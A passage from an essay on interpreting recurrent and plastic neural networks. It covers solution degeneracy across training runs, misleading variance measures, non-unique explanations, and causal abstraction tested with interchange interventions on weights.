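The method might help with plastic networks, because researchers could use it to compare a network with itself at two points in its lifetime. A low score would suggest that learning had replaced the mechanism, and a high score that learning had only adjusted it.

### Different runs, different solutions

Independent training runs can also produce different mechanisms. *Charting and navigating the space of solutions for recurrent neural networks* (2021) found qualitatively different solutions in networks with identical settings, and unfamiliar inputs revealed differences that the training inputs had not.

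He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same behavior, different mechanism*, counted how many neurons a solution uses. They trained 30 recurrent networks to report whether a sequence contains an odd or even number of ones, and all reached 100% accuracy. Then they replaced the activity of a few neurons with activity from a different sequence and checked whether the network's answer followed the replacement. The smallest group of neurons for which it did so more than 90% of the time had two neurons in ten networks, three in nineteen and four in one.

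These numbers depend partly on the threshold. A group that succeeds 91% of the time counts but one at 89% doesn't, so a tiny change in the network can change the reported size. In one language model, the size went from two components to three and back during training while accuracy stayed the same.

*Measuring and Controlling Solution Degeneracy across Task-Trained Recurrent Neural Networks* (Huang, Singh and colleagues, 2024) makes the largest comparison, covering 3,400 networks on four tasks. Harder versions of a task made the networks' dynamics more alike and their weights less alike. Larger networks were more alike in both. To compare weights, Huang and colleagues searched for the renumbering of neurons that brings two networks closest together. Their formula doesn't allow for sign flips, which can leave a tanh network's computation unchanged. Two networks that differ only in the signs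 of some neurons would count as far apart, and the distance would grow with the size of the weights, so some of the variation in weights may not be a difference in mechanism.

Researchers have often analysed only one evolved network, which cannot show which features of a mechanism recur across runs. *Multiple mechanisms of rhythm switching in recurrent neural networks* (2026) reports that, across training runs, the neurons behind the slowest rhythm stayed largely separate from the rest, while the relations between the faster rhythms varied.

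Attractors are not inevitable either. *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks* (2025) trained networks one after another and penalised each for activity that resembled its predecessors'. The later networks solved standard memory tasks without fixed points, holding the information in activity that kept changing. An attractor found in one evolved network is therefore a property of that network that could not have been inferred from the task alone.

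In some solutions, the most conspicuous activity isn't the activity that matters. *Efficiency and robustness partition the solution space for memory in recurrent networks* (Qian and Pehlevan, 2026) studies networks that have to reproduce a number after a delay. Favouring small weights led networks to hold the number in one persistent pattern of activity, whereas favouring low activity led them to pass it along something like a chain, with the signal growing on the way.

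In a simple chain of three neurons, each neuron passes twice its activity to the next and then falls silent. A stimulus of 1 produces activities of 1, 2 and 4 in turn, and a stimulus of −1 produces the same values with the opposite sign. The last neuron accounts for 76% of the variance and the first for 5%, so PCA would rank the last neuron first. But adding 0.1 to the first neuron during the first step changes the final output by 0.4, while adding 0.1 to the last neuron during that step changes nothing, because the added activity is gone before the output. This problem is separate from the smooth curves that PCA produces from random walks, because the pattern here is real but its variance is a misleading measure of its importance.

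### When an explanation need not be unique

Méloux and colleagues discuss a pragmatic reply to their own findings. If an explanation correctly predicts what a network will do and how it will respond to interventions, it may not matter that other explanations do too.

This reply is entirely convincing for the rescaled coefficients. Every version predicts the same behaviour in every environment, so we can derive a bee's or a robot's behaviour from whichever version is convenient. The only precaution is to describe interventions on the weights in that version's units. Adding 0.1 to a plastic weight changes the effective weight by 0.05 if the coefficient is 0.5, and by 0.5 if it is 5.

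The reply is weaker when two explanations agree only on the experiments done so far. For single lists, either of Miconi and Kay's solutions, active or passive, could have explained both kinds of network, but only the active one can join two lists. An explanation that isn't unique is good enough for a purpose if all its rivals make the same predictions for the cases that purpose involves, which is hard to verify when nobody has listed the rivals.

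He and colleagues turn this into a calculation. Their quantity D measures how much information one trial provides, on average, for telling the true mechanism apart from the hardest-to-distinguish mechanism that would make a claim false. With an accepted error rate of α, establishing the claim takes at least

log(1/α) / D

trials on average. For an error rate of 5%, log(1/α) is about 3, so 0.3 units of information per trial means at least ten trials. If D is zero, no number of trials is enough.

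In one constructed example, two networks of noisy on/off units, one with loops and one without, have exactly the same probability of every output for every input at the moment of response. Testing inputs and outputs at that moment can therefore never distinguish them, but recording one internal unit does so with odds of 20 to 1 after about 17 trials. In another example, two units stay hidden, and recordings of the rest determine only the product of the hidden units' reliabilities, however long they continue, while setting one hidden unit once is enough to separate the possibilities.

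### Causal abstraction when the weights are variables

Causal abstraction precisely defines what it means for a network to carry out an algorithm. It requires a mapping that translates the network's internal states into values of the algorithm's variables. The algorithm is an abstraction of the network if intervening on the network and then translating always gives the same result as translating first and then making the matching intervention on the algorithm.

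The usual test is an interchange intervention, which gives part of the network the values it would have had for another input. *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger, 2025) applies this test to GPT-2 small after training it to add three numbers. For example, while the model is adding 2 + 3 + 4, a researcher might replace part of its activity with activity from 5 + 1 + 7.

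| The replaced part holds | Predicted answer |
|---|---|
| The first number | 5 + 3 + 4 = 12 |
| The sum of the first two | 6 + 4 = 10 |
| The sum of all three | 13 |

Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of such tests in which the network and the algorithm agree. The model kept the three numbers separate in the early layers and had added them all by about the next-to-last layer. In between, no single algorithm fitted well, and Pîslar and colleagues got better results by using different algorithms for different inputs. The hypothesis that a part holds the sum of all three numbers fitted perfectly at every layer, even where the model had not yet added any of them. A hypothesis that explains very little can get a perfect score because, if the replaced part contains all three numbers, the answer has to follow them however the model adds.

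To apply this to a plastic network, it is better to treat the weights as variables and the plasticity rule as the mechanism that sets them. In a network with fixed weights, the weights are instead part of the mechanisms that turn one activity into the next. Treating plastic weights as variables lets activity and weights affect each other without circular dependency, because each weight at each time is a separate variable that depends only on earlier ones. One lifetime of Miconi's network would have about 3.4 million variables, counting only activities and plastic weights.

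Setting a plastic weight to 0.3 at trial 50 fixes a variable, whereas freezing the weights replaces the mechanism that updates them with one that leaves them unchanged. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) covers both kinds of intervention because it extends the theory of causal abstraction from fixing variables to replacing mechanisms.

The algorithm also needs variables for what the network has learned. For the network that learns an order, these would be the eight items' positions and a record of which items have appeared together. An interchange intervention could go as follows:

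1. Run two lifetimes with the same eight items in different orders.
2. After 20 trials, give the first network the second network's plastic weights.
3. Check that it now chooses by the second order.
4. Let it make an error, and check that the items move as the algorithm predicts from the second network's positions and pairs.

Unlike an ordinary interchange intervention, the fourth step tests how the network learns. The items have to be the same because the weights store responses to particular patterns, which would not apply to new ones.

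Swapping all the plastic weights is an easy test, like the sum of all three numbers, because it replaces every learned variable at once. A harder test would move only item C. Each neuron's input at the moment of choice is a weighted sum, so a researcher can calculate a small change to the plastic weights that shifts C towards the top and leaves the other seven items at least approximately where they are. The network should then rank C higher, and the neighbours it has learned for C should stay the same.

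The mapping from weights to positions must also stay the same throughout a lifetime and work for lifetimes that the analyst didn't use to construct it. If the analyst can choose a new mapping for every trial, almost any algorithm will fit, as it did for the XOR network. The mapping should use the coefficient times the plastic weight, because the plastic weight alone changes with an arbitrary choice of units.

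The algorithm that best describes some networks may contain no learned variable. When a robot's weights rise and fall with its stride, one variable for the phase of the stride might account for both the joints and the weights. An interchange between two robots at the same phase should then change almost nothing, and one between robots half a stride apart should briefly disrupt the gait.
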